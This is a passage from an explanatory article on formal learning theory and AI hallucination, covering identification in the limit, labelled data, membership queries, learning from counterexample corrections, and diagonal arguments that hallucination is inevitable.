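Finite thickness isn't necessary, though. If exactly one statement is false and it could be any of them, every statement belongs to infinitely many candidates. But no candidate contains another, so the learner cannot overgeneralise. It reads only true statements, and it can guess that the false one is the lowest-numbered statement it has not yet read. Every true statement numbered below the false one eventually appears, and from then on the guess is correct.

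Small changes to a class can determine whether it is learnable. Angluin studied sets of strings given by patterns such as a(bc)×, which stands for an a followed by copies of bc. A learner can identify the class of all such sets from positive data if × means "one or more copies", but if × means "zero or more copies", it can do so only if the alphabet has one letter.

### Training on accurate text

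One proposal for preventing hallucinations is to train models only on text that fact-checkers have approved. But every learner fails on the cut-off example even with positive data, which are cleaner and more complete than any text such a project could produce. Removing errors from the training text keeps a model from learning those errors, but it does not show which of the missing statements are false. Premise 1 of the argument for correction holds, since the truth is among the candidates, but premise 2 fails, because nobody identifies any falsehoods.

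A learner that can't identify the truth set can still avoid asserting falsehoods, because generation in the limit is possible for every countable class. But Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, prove that a learner can eventually produce every unseen truth and no falsehood if and only if the class is identifiable. For classes that aren't identifiable, like the cut-off example, a model trained only on accurate text must therefore either leave out some truths or risk asserting falsehoods.

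This conclusion depends on which statements the text may contain. An accurate astronomy book can deny a falsehood, as in "the comet did not return a fourth time". If the domain included a denial of every falsehood, and the stream eventually presented all the denials, positive data would carry the same information as labelled data. The learner could then guess K_∞ until it read a denial. Real text contains many denials, but mostly of falsehoods that somebody already believed or might well believe. Nobody had reason to write that PGGB does not stand for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" before a chatbot produced that answer.

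### Random data

To test whether the impossibility comes entirely from the adversary's ordering, theorists draw the data at random. The adversary still picks the truth set K, but instead of an order it picks a probability distribution that gives every true statement a positive probability and every false statement zero probability. The learner sees independent draws from this distribution. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) defines a class as identifiable in this setting if a single learner succeeds for every truth set and every such distribution.

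Any learner that succeeds on adversarial data also succeeds on random data. A statement with probability p is absent from the first n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, every true statement eventually appears, and the draws form a positive stream.

Drawing the true statements at random doesn't make learning easier when the learner doesn't know the distribution. Angluin proved in 1988 that if a class violates the tell-tale condition, then for every learner there is a truth set and a distribution on which the learner fails with probability at least 1/3.

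In the cut-off example, the adversary can achieve this by making truths rare instead of delaying them. Suppose a learner identifies every K_n under every distribution. The adversary starts with any distribution on K_1. After some number n_1 of draws, the learner guesses K_1 with a probability of at least 90%. The adversary then gives statement 3 a positive probability so small that 3 will almost certainly not appear in the first n_1 draws. The truth is now K_2, but at step n_1 the learner will still very probably guess K_1. After some larger number n_2 of draws, it guesses K_2 with a probability of at least 90%. The adversary then adds statement 5 with a probability too small to matter before step n_2, and continues through all the odd numbers. In the final distribution every number has a positive probability, so the truth is K_∞. Yet at steps n_1, n_2, n_3 and so on, the learner very probably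 guesses K_1, K_2, K_3 and so on.

Kalavasis and colleagues show in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that wrong guesses may not even become rarer as the learner sees more data. If a class violates Angluin's condition, then for every learner there is a distribution under which the chance of a wrong guess keeps returning to about 1/2 or more, however much data the learner has seen. If the chance of error instead eventually stayed below 1/2 by some fixed margin, one could split the data into batches, run a copy of the learner on each batch, and adopt the majority's guess. As the number of batches grew, the majority's chance of error would fall so fast that, with probability 1, it would make only finitely many errors, which would contradict Angluin's result.

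If a class satisfies the condition, the chance of error can fall almost exponentially with the number of draws. But the speed depends on constants that vary with the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use the result to calculate how many draws are enough.

These negative results show that each learner fails on some distribution, but real text may not follow any of those distributions. Learners that know something about how often truths appear can sometimes succeed. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) gives a method that identifies any set in a listed class of decidable sets with probability 1, provided the learner can compute a lower bound on the probability of each statement under each candidate set. The cut-off example is such a class. Suppose the learner knows that statement 7, if true, has at least a 1% chance of appearing at each draw. The chance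 of 1,000 draws without it would then be at most about 1 in 23,000, so its absence would be strong evidence that it is false.

To make only finitely many errors, the learner has to apply stricter tests as it goes. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* proves that this works when the learner knows the full distribution that goes with each candidate. To test a candidate on the first n statements, the learner waits for enough draws, m, that n(1 − p)^m is below 2^(−n), where p is the probability of the rarest true statement among those n. If p is 1%, testing the first 10 statements takes 919 draws. The learner then guesses the first candidate that agrees with the data on all n statements. Because the error bounds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum, the learner makes only finitely many errors with probability 1. (The sum is infinite for the model whose t-th answer is wrong with probability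 1/t.) Horning proved a similar result for context-free grammars with probabilities attached to their rules, although Gold's theorem rules out identifying the context-free languages from adversarial data.

These methods work because they use knowledge about the people who write the text. If a sitting president had resigned last year, thousands of articles would mention it, so a model could reasonably treat their absence as evidence that no resignation happened. But a large body of text may mention a minor official's birthday once or never, whatever the date is. For such facts nobody can supply a useful lower bound, and the absence of a statement is almost no evidence that it is false.

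## Learning from statements marked true or false

With labelled data, a learner can identify any *countable* hypothesis class, including the cut-off example, which no learner can identify from positive data. A class is countable if its candidates fit on a list, L_1, L_2, L_3, ..., that may never end but gives each candidate a finite position. Gold's proof uses *identification by enumeration*, in which the learner guesses, at each step, the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far.

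Suppose the truth set K first appears at position k in the list. Each of the k − 1 earlier candidates disagrees with K about at least one statement. The label for that statement eventually arrives and rules the candidate out for good. No label rules out K, so once all the earlier candidates are ruled out, the learner always guesses K. It only moves down the list, so it changes its guess at most k − 1 times.

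The same rule fails on positive data, which never contradict a candidate that is too large. It works on labelled data only if the labels are right, since one wrong label can make this learner permanently discard the correct candidate.

Suppose the learner lists the cut-off example as K_∞, K_1, K_2, K_3 and so on, the truth is K_3, and the labels arrive in the same order as in the earlier run.

| Label revealed | First candidate that fits |
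|---|---|
| 2 is true | K_∞ |
| 1 is true | K_∞ |
| 11 is false | K_1 |
| 5 is true | K_3 |
| 4 is true | K_3 |
| 7 is false | K_3 |

The learner is right from the fourth label, two labels before anyone could be certain, but it changes its mind one more time than the learner that made no guess until only one candidate was left. If the truth is K_n, an adversary can force n changes by first revealing a distant falsehood and then labelling 3, 5, 7 and so on one at a time.

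K_∞ can be anywhere on the list as long as its position is finite. A learner that tries all of K_1, K_2, K_3 and so on before K_∞ never reaches it.

For some classes the learner doesn't need to search a list. In *Learning from Informants* (2018), Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel consider the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. A learner can guess that the set contains everything except the numbers labelled false so far. After reading that 60 is in the set and 2 is not, it guesses everything except 2. Each new number labelled false corrects the guess, and because only finitely many numbers are missing, the guess is eventually right and stays right.

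Aschenbach and colleagues also prove a result relevant to premise 4 (corrections stick). If a computable learner can identify a class from labelled data, then some learner can do so while changing its guess only when the data contradict that guess and never returning to a set it has abandoned. This is not always possible with positive data.

Labels also help when the examples are drawn at random. Kalavasis and colleagues show that every countable class has a learner whose chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of labeled examples.

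### Letting the learner ask

In labelled data the adversary controls the order, so it can delay a decisive label for as long as it likes. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, let the learner choose what to check. The adversary still presents a true statement at each step, but the learner may then ask whether one statement of its choice is true, and the answer is always correct. Computer scientists call such a question a *membership query*. At step t, the learner does the following:

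1. It adds the statement it has just read to P, its set of known truths.
2. It asks about statement t, and adds it to P if it is true or to N, the set of known falsehoods, if it is not.
3. It guesses the first candidate among L_1, ..., L_t that contains everything in P and nothing in N.

Again let K be at position k. For each earlier candidate L_j, let d_j be the lowest-numbered statement on which L_j and K disagree. By step d_j the learner has asked about that statement and ruled out L_j, so its guess is correct from step t* = max(k, d_1, ..., d_(k−1)) onward.

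This formula depends only on the list and the truth set, not on the order in which the adversary presents true statements. By step t*, the learner's own questions have covered every statement up to t*, so no order can make it finish later, though a helpful one may let it finish sooner.

In the cut-off example, K_3 is fourth on the list. It first disagrees with K_1 at statement 3, with K_2 at statement 5 and with K_∞ at statement 7, so t* is 7. For K_n, t* is 2n + 1, so if the comet breaks up after its fiftieth return, the learner is wrong until step 101. The learner can't calculate t* without knowing the truth, and no single step is late enough for every K_n.

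By choosing its questions better, a learner can establish K_50 after 12 of them instead of 101. It could ask about the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th, 32nd and 64th returns, hear that the 64th doesn't happen, and then halve the remaining gap five times.

Membership queries are much less powerful if the learner must eventually stop asking and announce the answer. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), Lange and Zilles showed that membership queries then suffice for exactly the classes that can be finitely identified from labelled data. The cut-off example is not one of these classes, because it includes K_∞.

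The learner must also be able to keep asking questions indefinitely. Bai and colleagues prove that a learner with a fixed number of questions can do no more than a learner with none. Their proof is about generation, but it also works for identification. A learner without questions can simulate one that asks them, answering "true" if the statement has already appeared in the data and "false" otherwise. These answers change only from "false" to "true", and a fixed number of questions allows only finitely many changes, so from some step on all the answers are correct. A single round of fact-checking, however large, therefore doesn't make the cut-off example learnable.

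The choice of falsehoods shown to a learner can matter more than their number. *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) surveys settings between positive and labelled data, including ones where the learner receives counterexamples to its own guesses. Adding a fixed number of arbitrary falsehoods to positive data does not make any more classes learnable. But two falsehoods chosen by a teacher who knows the truth are enough to identify any set whose members a program can list, because the teacher can encode a description of the set in the choice.

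### When any set might be the truth

The positive result depends on the list. To see what happens without one, suppose the learner must predict each label before seeing it. A learner that identifies the truth set can predict from its current guess and make only finitely many errors. So if no learner can keep its errors finite, none can identify the truth set.

If any set of statements might be the truth set, the adversary can wait for each prediction and reveal the opposite label. Every prediction is then wrong, and the labels still describe a possible truth set. If the learner's rule is deterministic, an adversary who knows it can work out the predictions in advance and fix the truth set before the game starts. A learner that tosses a coin does better, but it is still wrong about half the time.

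When the statements are numbered, every learner fails in this way on at least one truth set in any uncountable class. Suppose a learner uses no randomness and receives the statements in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. The steps at which it errs determine the truth set, because running the learner and reversing its predictions at those steps gives the correct labels. Different truth sets therefore produce different lists of errors. There are only countably many finite lists of steps, so the learner makes finitely many errors on only countably many truth sets.

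*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) gives a general condition that also covers uncountable domains. A learner can keep its number of errors within a bound that depends only on the truth if and only if the hypothesis class is a countable union of classes that each allow a fixed bound. For example, suppose exactly one point on a line is special. There are uncountably many candidates, but a learner that predicts "not this one" until it is corrected makes at most one error.

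### Computable truths and computable learners

One way to restrict the possible truths is to require that the set of true statements be *computable*, meaning that some computer program can decide whether each statement is true. Each program is a finite text, so there are only countably many programs and hence countably many computable sets. A learner without computational limits can therefore identify any computable set of true statements by enumeration.

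A computer can't follow the same rule. The list must contain only programs that label every statement true or false, and, as with the halting problem, no program can determine which programs do this.

A cleverer rule would not help either. For any computable learner that always makes a prediction, a program can generate labels that the learner always mispredicts. The program runs the learner on statement 1 and labels that statement the opposite of what the learner predicts. It then gives the learner this label, runs it on statement 2, reverses the prediction again, and continues. Because a program generates the labels, they define a computable truth set. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*, after Georg Cantor's method of constructing something that differs from the first item on a list in the first place, from the second item in the second place, and so on.

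Putnam used an argument of this kind against Carnap's theory of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains how a generalised version defeats Ray Solomonoff's attempt at a universal method of prediction. Sterkenburg draws a similar lesson from machine learning, that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

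Computing the set that defeats a learner involves running the learner, so it takes at least as much work as computing the learner's predictions. This suggests a weaker assumption that a computer can use, which is that every possible truth set has a program that decides it within a known time limit. The computer can then list the candidates by stopping any program that runs over the limit. Enumeration works again under this assumption, although the learner needs more time than the programs on its list.

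### "Hallucination is inevitable"

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, applied the diagonal argument to language models. They make the following assumptions:

- At every stage of training, the model is a computer program that answers every prompt.
- There are infinitely many prompts, and each has exactly one right answer.
- Any computable function from prompts to answers could be the truth.
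- The model learns about the truth only from examples of prompts with their right answers, and it sees finitely many before its developers release it.

They define a model as hallucinating if at every stage of training it answers at least one prompt incorrectly. They prove that for every such model there is a computable truth for which the model is wrong on infinitely many prompts at every stage of training.

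The table below shows how the construction begins. The answers are numbers, and stage n is the model after it has received the first n − 1 right answers. The right answer to question n is the smallest number that none of the first n stages gives as its answer to that question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stage 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
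| Stage 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stage 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Stage 4 has learned the first three answers and gets them right. It gets question 4 and every later question wrong, because the construction makes the right answer to each of them differ from stage 4's answer. More training only moves the first error to a later question.

The theorem establishes only that for every model, there is some possible set of correct answers that the model fails to match. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in real models, since the formal world is part of the real one. But the proof constructs that set by running the model and contradicting its answers, whereas the chemical symbol for gold doesn't depend on what any model answers.

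The argument does work for a few real questions. For example, a user could give a model a copy of its own program and ask for an answer different from the one the program will give to this question. Any definite answer would be wrong, although the model could still decline to answer.

OpenAI's researchers reply with a counterexample, a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. The diagonal argument can still produce a formal world in which the calculator gets unseen sums wrong, but that world has different arithmetic, in which 3 + 8 does not equal 11.

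Xu and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their theorem doesn't cover models with outside sources of knowledge, such as databases. Their result is best read as a limit on models that learn only from examples and have to answer every question.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that a limit remains even when a model may abstain. Take a formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. It proves some statements and refutes others by proving their negations. No program can always respond, say "yes" to every provable statement, say "no" to every refutable one, and abstain only on the rest. A program that always responds and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes.

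The obstacle doesn't arise for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle answer every question correctly. Xu and colleagues still list this domain as prone to hallucination, because the time needed to answer grows doubly exponentially with the length of the question, and existing models take much less time than that.

### Infinitely many errors and frequent errors

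A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use, if those questions rarely come up. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. If each positive integer i is drawn with probability (1/2)^i, the infinitely many integers above 20 together come up less than once in a million draws on average.

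One training method provably makes the probability of a wrong answer as small as desired, given enough correct examples drawn from the same distribution as the questions. This holds for every truth, computable or not, and every distribution of questions. The method memorises the examples and gives a blank reply to any question it hasn't seen.

If this memoriser keeps learning while people use it, its errors become rarer but never stop, because new questions keep coming. If blank replies count as errors and the questions follow the distribution above, it makes about 20 errors in its first million answers, and about one more each time the number of answers doubles.

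So the diagonal argument can't explain why present models err as often as they do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from such an argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because the frequency of errors depends on which questions people ask. In the table above, stage 4 is wrong on all but three questions, but its users would rarely see an error if they mostly asked those three.

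The positive theorem is limited by the amount of data a learner may need. An alphabet of 27 characters allows about 4 × 10^28 questions of 20 characters, and a memoriser might need examples of nearly all of them. Suzuki and colleagues show that without assumptions about the structure of language, no method can learn from much less data in the worst case. They therefore attribute errors in practice to the data or the algorithms, but those errors could still be very hard to remove.

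Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects the diagonal argument for other reasons. Real prompts have limited length, so there are only finitely many, and a model could in theory memorise the answers to all of them. This is correct, but there are too many possible prompts for it to help much in practice. Xu also objects that many questions have several acceptable answers, and that "I don't know" shouldn't count as an error.

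Bowen Xu still considers hallucination inevitable, because a model must generalise from past experience and the future may not resemble the past. A model that didn't generalise would be useless, since it couldn't answer even simple sums missing from its records. Xu's argument is a good reason to doubt that a model's generalisations can ever be certain, but it doesn't show that errors continue for ever. In the cut-off example, the past never guarantees the comet's next return, yet a learner with labelled data makes only finitely many errors.

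### Is the truth among the candidates?

If the labels are complete and correct, a learner can eventually stop making errors as long as its list includes the truth, as premise 1 assumes. But no list can include every possible truth, because there are too many sets of statements to number. A computer can't even list all the computable sets. Premise 1 is therefore always an assumption about the world, and it is false if the truth is missing from the list.

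For real models, memory is a more immediate problem than countability. A network with a fixed number of parameters, each stored with limited precision, can represent only finitely many hypotheses, and the truth may not be one of them. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study models that must memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove that when such facts are a small share of the plausible claims, the best use of limited memory gives some falsehoods high confidence, even with perfect data and optimal training. Correcting one of those falsehoods doesn't give the model more memory.

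If the truth is not on the list, a learner can still do nearly as well as the best candidate. Lu proves that for suitable classes, including all countable ones, the expected number of errors beyond the best candidate's grows roughly as the square root of T, the number of predictions. These extra errors therefore become rarer, but the best candidate may keep making errors forever. For example, suppose statements 1, 5, 9 and so on are true, while 3, 7, 11 and so on are false. Every candidate in the cut-off example is then wrong about a quarter of all statements in the long run.

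Here the labels show that premise 1 has failed, because the falsity of 3 rules out everything except K_1 and the truth of 5 rules out K_1. With a longer list of candidates, the labels may never show the failure. If the candidates are all the sets that leave out finitely many numbers, every finite run of labels fits some candidate. The learner that guesses "everything except the numbers labelled false so far" then keeps accepting corrections and never reaches the truth. An observer with the same labels can never distinguish it from a learner that has just received its last correction.

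## Learning from corrections of one's own mistakes

Labelled data mark every statement as true or false, even those the learner would never assert, but people who correct a model mostly react to the falsehoods it produces. *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (Jain and Kinber, 2004) studies a version of Gold's game with this kind of feedback.

At each step the learner reads a true statement and names a hypothesis. If the hypothesis includes any falsehoods, a teacher immediately picks one and returns it. Otherwise the teacher stays silent. The teacher never points out a missing truth, but every truth eventually appears in the data.

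With this help, a computer can identify every hypothesis class for which a program can list the candidates L_1, L_2, L_3 and so on, and can decide whether any given statement belongs to any given candidate. The cut-off example meets both conditions, and so do the regular and the context-free languages, which no learner can identify from positive data alone.

### Why corrections are enough

The learner again uses identification by enumeration. It guesses the first candidate on the list that contains every true statement it has read and none of the falsehoods the teacher has returned.

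As with full labels, the learner only moves down the list and never passes the truth set K, at position k, so it must settle on some L_j with j at most k. If L_j were not K, it would either include a falsehood or leave out a truth. In the first case the teacher would return a falsehood from L_j, and in the second a missing truth would eventually appear in the data. The learner would drop L_j in both cases, so the L_j it settles on must be K.

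The learner changes its mind after every correction, and it does so at most k − 1 times. It therefore needs at most k − 1 corrections, even if its wrong hypotheses contain infinitely many falsehoods. Under premise 2, someone finds every falsehood, but this learner needs someone to find only one in each wrong hypothesis that it would otherwise keep.

The teacher's silence can be as useful as a correction. In the cut-off example, the learner can start by guessing K_∞. If the teacher returns nothing, no statement is false, and the learner is certain that the comet returns forever. No finite number of labels could justify that certainty. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), an analysis of a method for writing computer programs automatically, describes the same strategy for learning languages, in which the learner first guesses the set of all strings and knows the guess is correct if it has no counterexample.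 The strategy works only because the teacher knows the truth about infinitely many statements and answers at once.

### Small falsehoods, distant falsehoods and a bare "wrong"

How much a learner can infer from a correction depends on what the teacher provides. Suppose the comet breaks up after its third return, so K is K_3, and the learner has guessed K_∞ before reading any data.

| The teacher's response to K_∞ | Candidates still possible |
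|---|---|
| 7, which the learner knows to be the smallest falsehood | K_3 |
| 1,001, which may or may not be the smallest | K_1 to K_500 |
| "Wrong", with no example | every K_n |
| Silence, when corrections may come late | all, including K_∞ |

If the teacher always returns the smallest falsehood, the learner changes its mind at most once. If the teacher may return any falsehood, the learner can narrow the range by guessing K_250. If the teacher corrects this guess, the truth is an earlier candidate; otherwise, it is K_250 or a later one. Repeatedly halving the range takes about nine guesses for 500 candidates. But the teacher could have returned a number a million times larger than 1,001, so no fixed number of changes is always enough. Jain and Kinber make this comparison for a class with the same structure, consisting of the sets {0, ..., n} and the set of all numbers.

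A learner with full labels can limit itself to one change by withholding a guess. Withholding doesn't help a learner that depends on arbitrary corrections, because it finds out about further falsehoods only by making further false guesses.

In other classes, corrections reduce the number of mind changes a learner needs. Jain and Kinber report that some classes take n − 1 changes with corrections and 2^n − 2 with full labels, which is the largest possible gap. For n = 11, that is 10 changes against 2,046. A learner with labels can imitate one with corrections by assuming that its current guess contains no falsehood. If a label later refutes this assumption, the learner has to redo everything that followed, so each additional guess roughly doubles the number of changes.

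Telling a learner the smallest falsehood in its hypothesis reduces the number of times it changes its mind, but doesn't make any more classes learnable than just telling it "wrong". A learner that hears "wrong" about K_∞ can find the smallest falsehood by temporarily adopting single statements as its hypothesis. It guesses {1}, then {2}, then {3} and so on, until the teacher first objects, at {7}. Each test is a change of hypothesis, so this method can take many changes.

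Jain and Kinber (2005), in *On Learning Languages from Positive Data*, show that when the teacher limits the number of corrections, 2n − 1 bare "wrong" answers can replace n corrections that each name the smallest falsehood in the learner's guess, and that some classes require that many. For each falsehood except the last, the learner uses one "wrong" to discover that its guess is false and another to locate the smallest falsehood. For the last, the learner doesn't need the second "wrong", because it can assume that the falsehood is the smallest statement in the guess that has not yet appeared in the data. This assumption may be wrong for a while, but it is eventually right.

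### Late corrections and forgetful learners

Jain and Kinber (2008), in *Language Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, prove that a learner can identify the same classes even if each correction arrives after an arbitrarily long but finite delay. The rule from the proof above still works. A wrong candidate may last for a billion steps, but if the learner keeps guessing it, a correction or a missing truth eventually rules it out. But silence no longer gives the learner certainty, because a correction to K_∞ might still be on its way.

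This result assumes that the learner remembers everything it has read. In *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (Jain and Kinber, 2006), the learner remembers only its current hypothesis, which may include a limited number of notes. With prompt corrections, such a learner can still identify every class that meets the two conditions. When the teacher does not correct a candidate, the learner knows that everything in the candidate is true. It can then include that candidate permanently in its later hypotheses, which preserves the truths in it that the learner has read and forgotten.

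The resulting hypothesis may combine several candidates with a few separate statements. A forgetful learner that is allowed to name only sets from the hypothesis class fails on some classes it could otherwise learn.

Delayed corrections can make a forgetful learner fail. Consider the class that contains every finite set of numbers and the set of all numbers. With prompt corrections, the learner first guesses the set of all numbers. If the teacher objects, it adds each number it reads from then on to its hypothesis. But if the objection comes late, the learner may already have read and forgotten some numbers in the target set, and the data need not repeat them. It can't record every number as a precaution, because its notes are part of its hypothesis, which would never settle if the target were the set of all numbers.

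Premise 4 therefore requires a model to retain its corrections, and may also require it to retain what it read between making a mistake and learning of it. A model does not always need complete records, though. In *Automatic learning*, Jain, Kinber and Stephan (2017) study very simple learning machines, called finite automata, on classes whose membership such machines can check. With corrections, these machines can learn all such classes using no more memory than the length of the longest statement read so far.

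### Falsehoods the learner did not assert

A list of known falsehoods helps less than corrections, because it doesn't depend on the learner's guesses. Shinohara proved in a 1986 thesis that a fixed number n of arbitrary falsehoods adds nothing to positive data, assuming every candidate leaves out at least n statements.

A learner that isn't given n falsehoods can supply them itself. At each step, it takes the n lowest-numbered statements it has not yet read and treats them as false. Early on, some of these statements may be true. But every truth eventually appears, so from some step on they are exactly the n lowest-numbered falsehoods, and a method that works with any n falsehoods must work with these.

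In the cut-off example, a single falsehood would help by ruling out K_∞, under which no statement is false. But if we add a statement 0 that is false under every candidate, an adversary can always supply 0, which rules out none of them. Teaching a model that a fixed set of popular myths is false has the same weakness, because those myths may have no bearing on the mistakes the model would make.

One falsehood chosen at random can help a learner more than any fixed number chosen by an adversary. Jain and Kinber prove this with statements arranged in infinitely many numbered columns. For each possible truth set, there is a number i such that program i lists the truths and column i contains all but finitely many of the falsehoods. A falsehood picked at random almost certainly comes from column i, so the learner can adopt the program with the same number as the falsehood's column. An adversary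 could instead pick a falsehood from another column.

The example depends on a special code that links falsehoods to programs and on an unusual kind of randomness, in which any finite set of falsehoods has probability zero. An ordinary probability distribution on a numbered list must give some individual statement a positive probability, so the random falsehood might be one of the misleading exceptions.

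### What full labels can still add

When the teacher responds to a hypothesis, it answers whether every statement in that hypothesis is true. Angluin called this kind of question a *subset query*. If the learner may also ask about sets other than its current hypothesis, but only finitely often, it can identify exactly the classes it could identify from corrections. If it may ask infinitely often, it can identify every set whose members a program can list.

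This difference helps to explain why corrections cannot always replace full labels. Jain and Kinber prove that computers can learn some classes from labelled data but not from true statements and corrections. Such a class can't meet both conditions, because the enumeration rule would learn any class that did. A learner can have any statement checked by adopting it as its whole hypothesis, but it can do this only finitely many times if it is to settle on the truth. With labelled data, it can keep its hypothesis and still receive verdicts.

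The obstacle is the limit on what a learner can compute. Without that limit, a learner could use corrections to identify every set that a program can list. A computer can come very close if it is allowed to keep changing its hypothesis forever and each hypothesis may be wrong about one statement. But such a learner may never stop making errors, so this result does not establish line 5 of the argument.

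Much current theory uses "feedback" to mean answers to membership queries, each of which concerns a single statement. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) estimates, for finite classes, how much such answers reduce the number of examples a learner needs before it produces only new truths. For ten candidates from one family of simple languages, with a two-letter alphabet and each candidate described by a machine with at most five states, the upper bound is 2^41 examples (about two trillion) without queries and 2^21 (about two million) with five answers. However, the learner has to choose which statements to ask about. With corrections, the teacher searches for the mistakes instead, and a single response may depend on infinitely many statements.

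### A checker who finds only small errors

Jain and Kinber themselves doubt that a teacher could promptly find falsehoods no matter how large they are. In the 2005 paper they suggest a more realistic checker, who returns a falsehood only if it is no larger than the largest true statement the learner has read so far. A statement's size is its number, which stands in for its length or difficulty.

Let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all numbers. Suppose the truth is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the learner guesses the set of all numbers. Every falsehood in the guess is 6 or larger, but the learner never reads a true statement larger than 5. The checker therefore never returns anything, and the learner may keep its guess forever.

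No other strategy succeeds on the whole class. Every falsehood is larger than every truth, so the checker never corrects a guess and the learner has only positive data. The adversary from Gold's proof, which waits for each finite guess before revealing the next number, can then keep the learner from settling on the set of all numbers. Jain and Kinber prove that learners fail on this class even if each hypothesis may contain finitely many errors and the learner may keep changing its hypothesis forever.

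If every candidate is infinite, the checker's limitation does not reduce the power of a learner that remembers its data. True statements of unlimited size keep arriving, so the limitation only delays corrections. In the cut-off example, suppose the truth is K_3, the learner guesses K_∞, and the data begin 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8. The checker returns nothing during the first six statements, but it can return 7 once the learner has read 8.

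The checker's size limit can still hurt forgetful learners, even when all the candidates are infinite, but it can also help them. Such a learner can adopt a hypothesis consisting of a single statement that it knows to be false. If the checker reports no error, the statement must be larger than everything the learner has read, so the learner recovers some information about data it has forgotten. For some classes, this makes the limited checker more useful than one that finds falsehoods of any size.

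The example with finite candidates resembles a field in which truths are known only up to a certain level of difficulty, but a model keeps making harder claims. More time doesn't help a checker that can't judge claims beyond that level.

### How much real checkers find

The teacher in the basic theorem never misses a wrong hypothesis. To stay silent about K_∞, it must know that infinitely many statements are all true, which nobody could establish by checking them one at a time. The theorem about delays requires much less of the teacher. It is enough for a grader to judge each statement correctly and work through everything the current hypothesis counts as true, since the grader will eventually reach any falsehood. The learner then eventually settles on the truth, although the learner will never know that the grader has nothing left to find.

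Some automatic graders come close to catching every mistake in a narrow domain. A calculator can check any sum, however long, given enough time and memory. Many others compare answers with a stored key. A grader for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, can detect wrong answers only because the test's makers have already established the right ones, so it can't find errors on questions outside the test.

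A fixed key is worse than the checker who finds only small errors, because it covers the same statements however much the learner reads. Suppose a key covers the first million statements in the cut-off example. The candidates K_500,000, K_500,001 and so on all agree with K_∞ about these statements. If the comet breaks up after its 600,000th return, the learner can't discover this from corrections based on the key. The learner has only positive data to distinguish these candidates, and no learner can identify all of them from positive data alone.

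Human fact-checkers can investigate questions that no answer key covers, but they have time to check only a small share of a model's answers. Suppose one answer in a million is false, and fact-checkers review 10,000 randomly chosen answers without making any mistakes. They have about a 1% chance of seeing even one error. For a 95% chance, they would have to review about three million. As errors become rarer, finding each one to correct takes more work. If the fact-checkers never stop sampling, they will eventually catch an error from any model that keeps making them at a fixed rate, but they may never catch a falsehood that the model would assert only in reply to a question nobody asks.

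Users read far more answers than fact-checkers can, but they can report only the errors they recognise. People who ask a chatbot what PGGB stands for usually don't know, so they are unlikely to notice a false answer. If nobody recognises a falsehood, the learner is in the situation *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes, where true examples accumulate but "explicit correction never arrives".

Jain and Kinber cite studies suggesting that children learning to speak are rarely, if ever, told which sentences are ungrammatical, though they do receive more than correct examples. For instance, parents may repeat a child's sentence in a corrected form. Their paper *One-Shot Learners Using Negative Counterexamples and Nearest Positive Examples* shows that a correction that supplies a right statement can sometimes help more than counterexamples together with all the true data. A user who reports the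 right answer along with the error may therefore help a model more than the teacher in the basic theorem does, though the user still has to notice the error.

The number of errors that checkers report isn't enough to work out what share they find, but one way to estimate it is to have two checkers examine the same answers independently. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 50, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second checker found half of the first checker's errors, which suggests that it finds about half of all errors and that there are about 100 in total. The two found 70 different errors between them, so about 30 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both checkers tend to miss the same errors, as is likely with obscure ones, and it leaves out any falsehood that neither could recognise.

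## Saying only true things without knowing the whole truth

A learner can stop asserting falsehoods without ever being corrected. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible from positive data alone for every countable hypothesis class, meaning that from some step on, the learner outputs only new truths. The theorem requires every hypothesis in the class to be infinite, because otherwise the learner could run out of new truths.

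### Moving to smaller candidates

A cautious learner can output only statements that all the remaining candidates share. This works in the cut-off example, where every candidate contains the even numbers, but it fails in other cases. Suppose the truth set consists of a regular sequence, such as 100, 107, 114 and so on, together with any finite set of other numbers. Everything the learner has read might belong to the finite set, so no unread number is ever certain to be true.

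A learner can still succeed in this example by taking the two largest numbers it has read and adding their difference to the larger one. After 107 and 121, it outputs 135. There are only finitely many extra numbers, so eventually the two largest numbers it has read always belong to the sequence.

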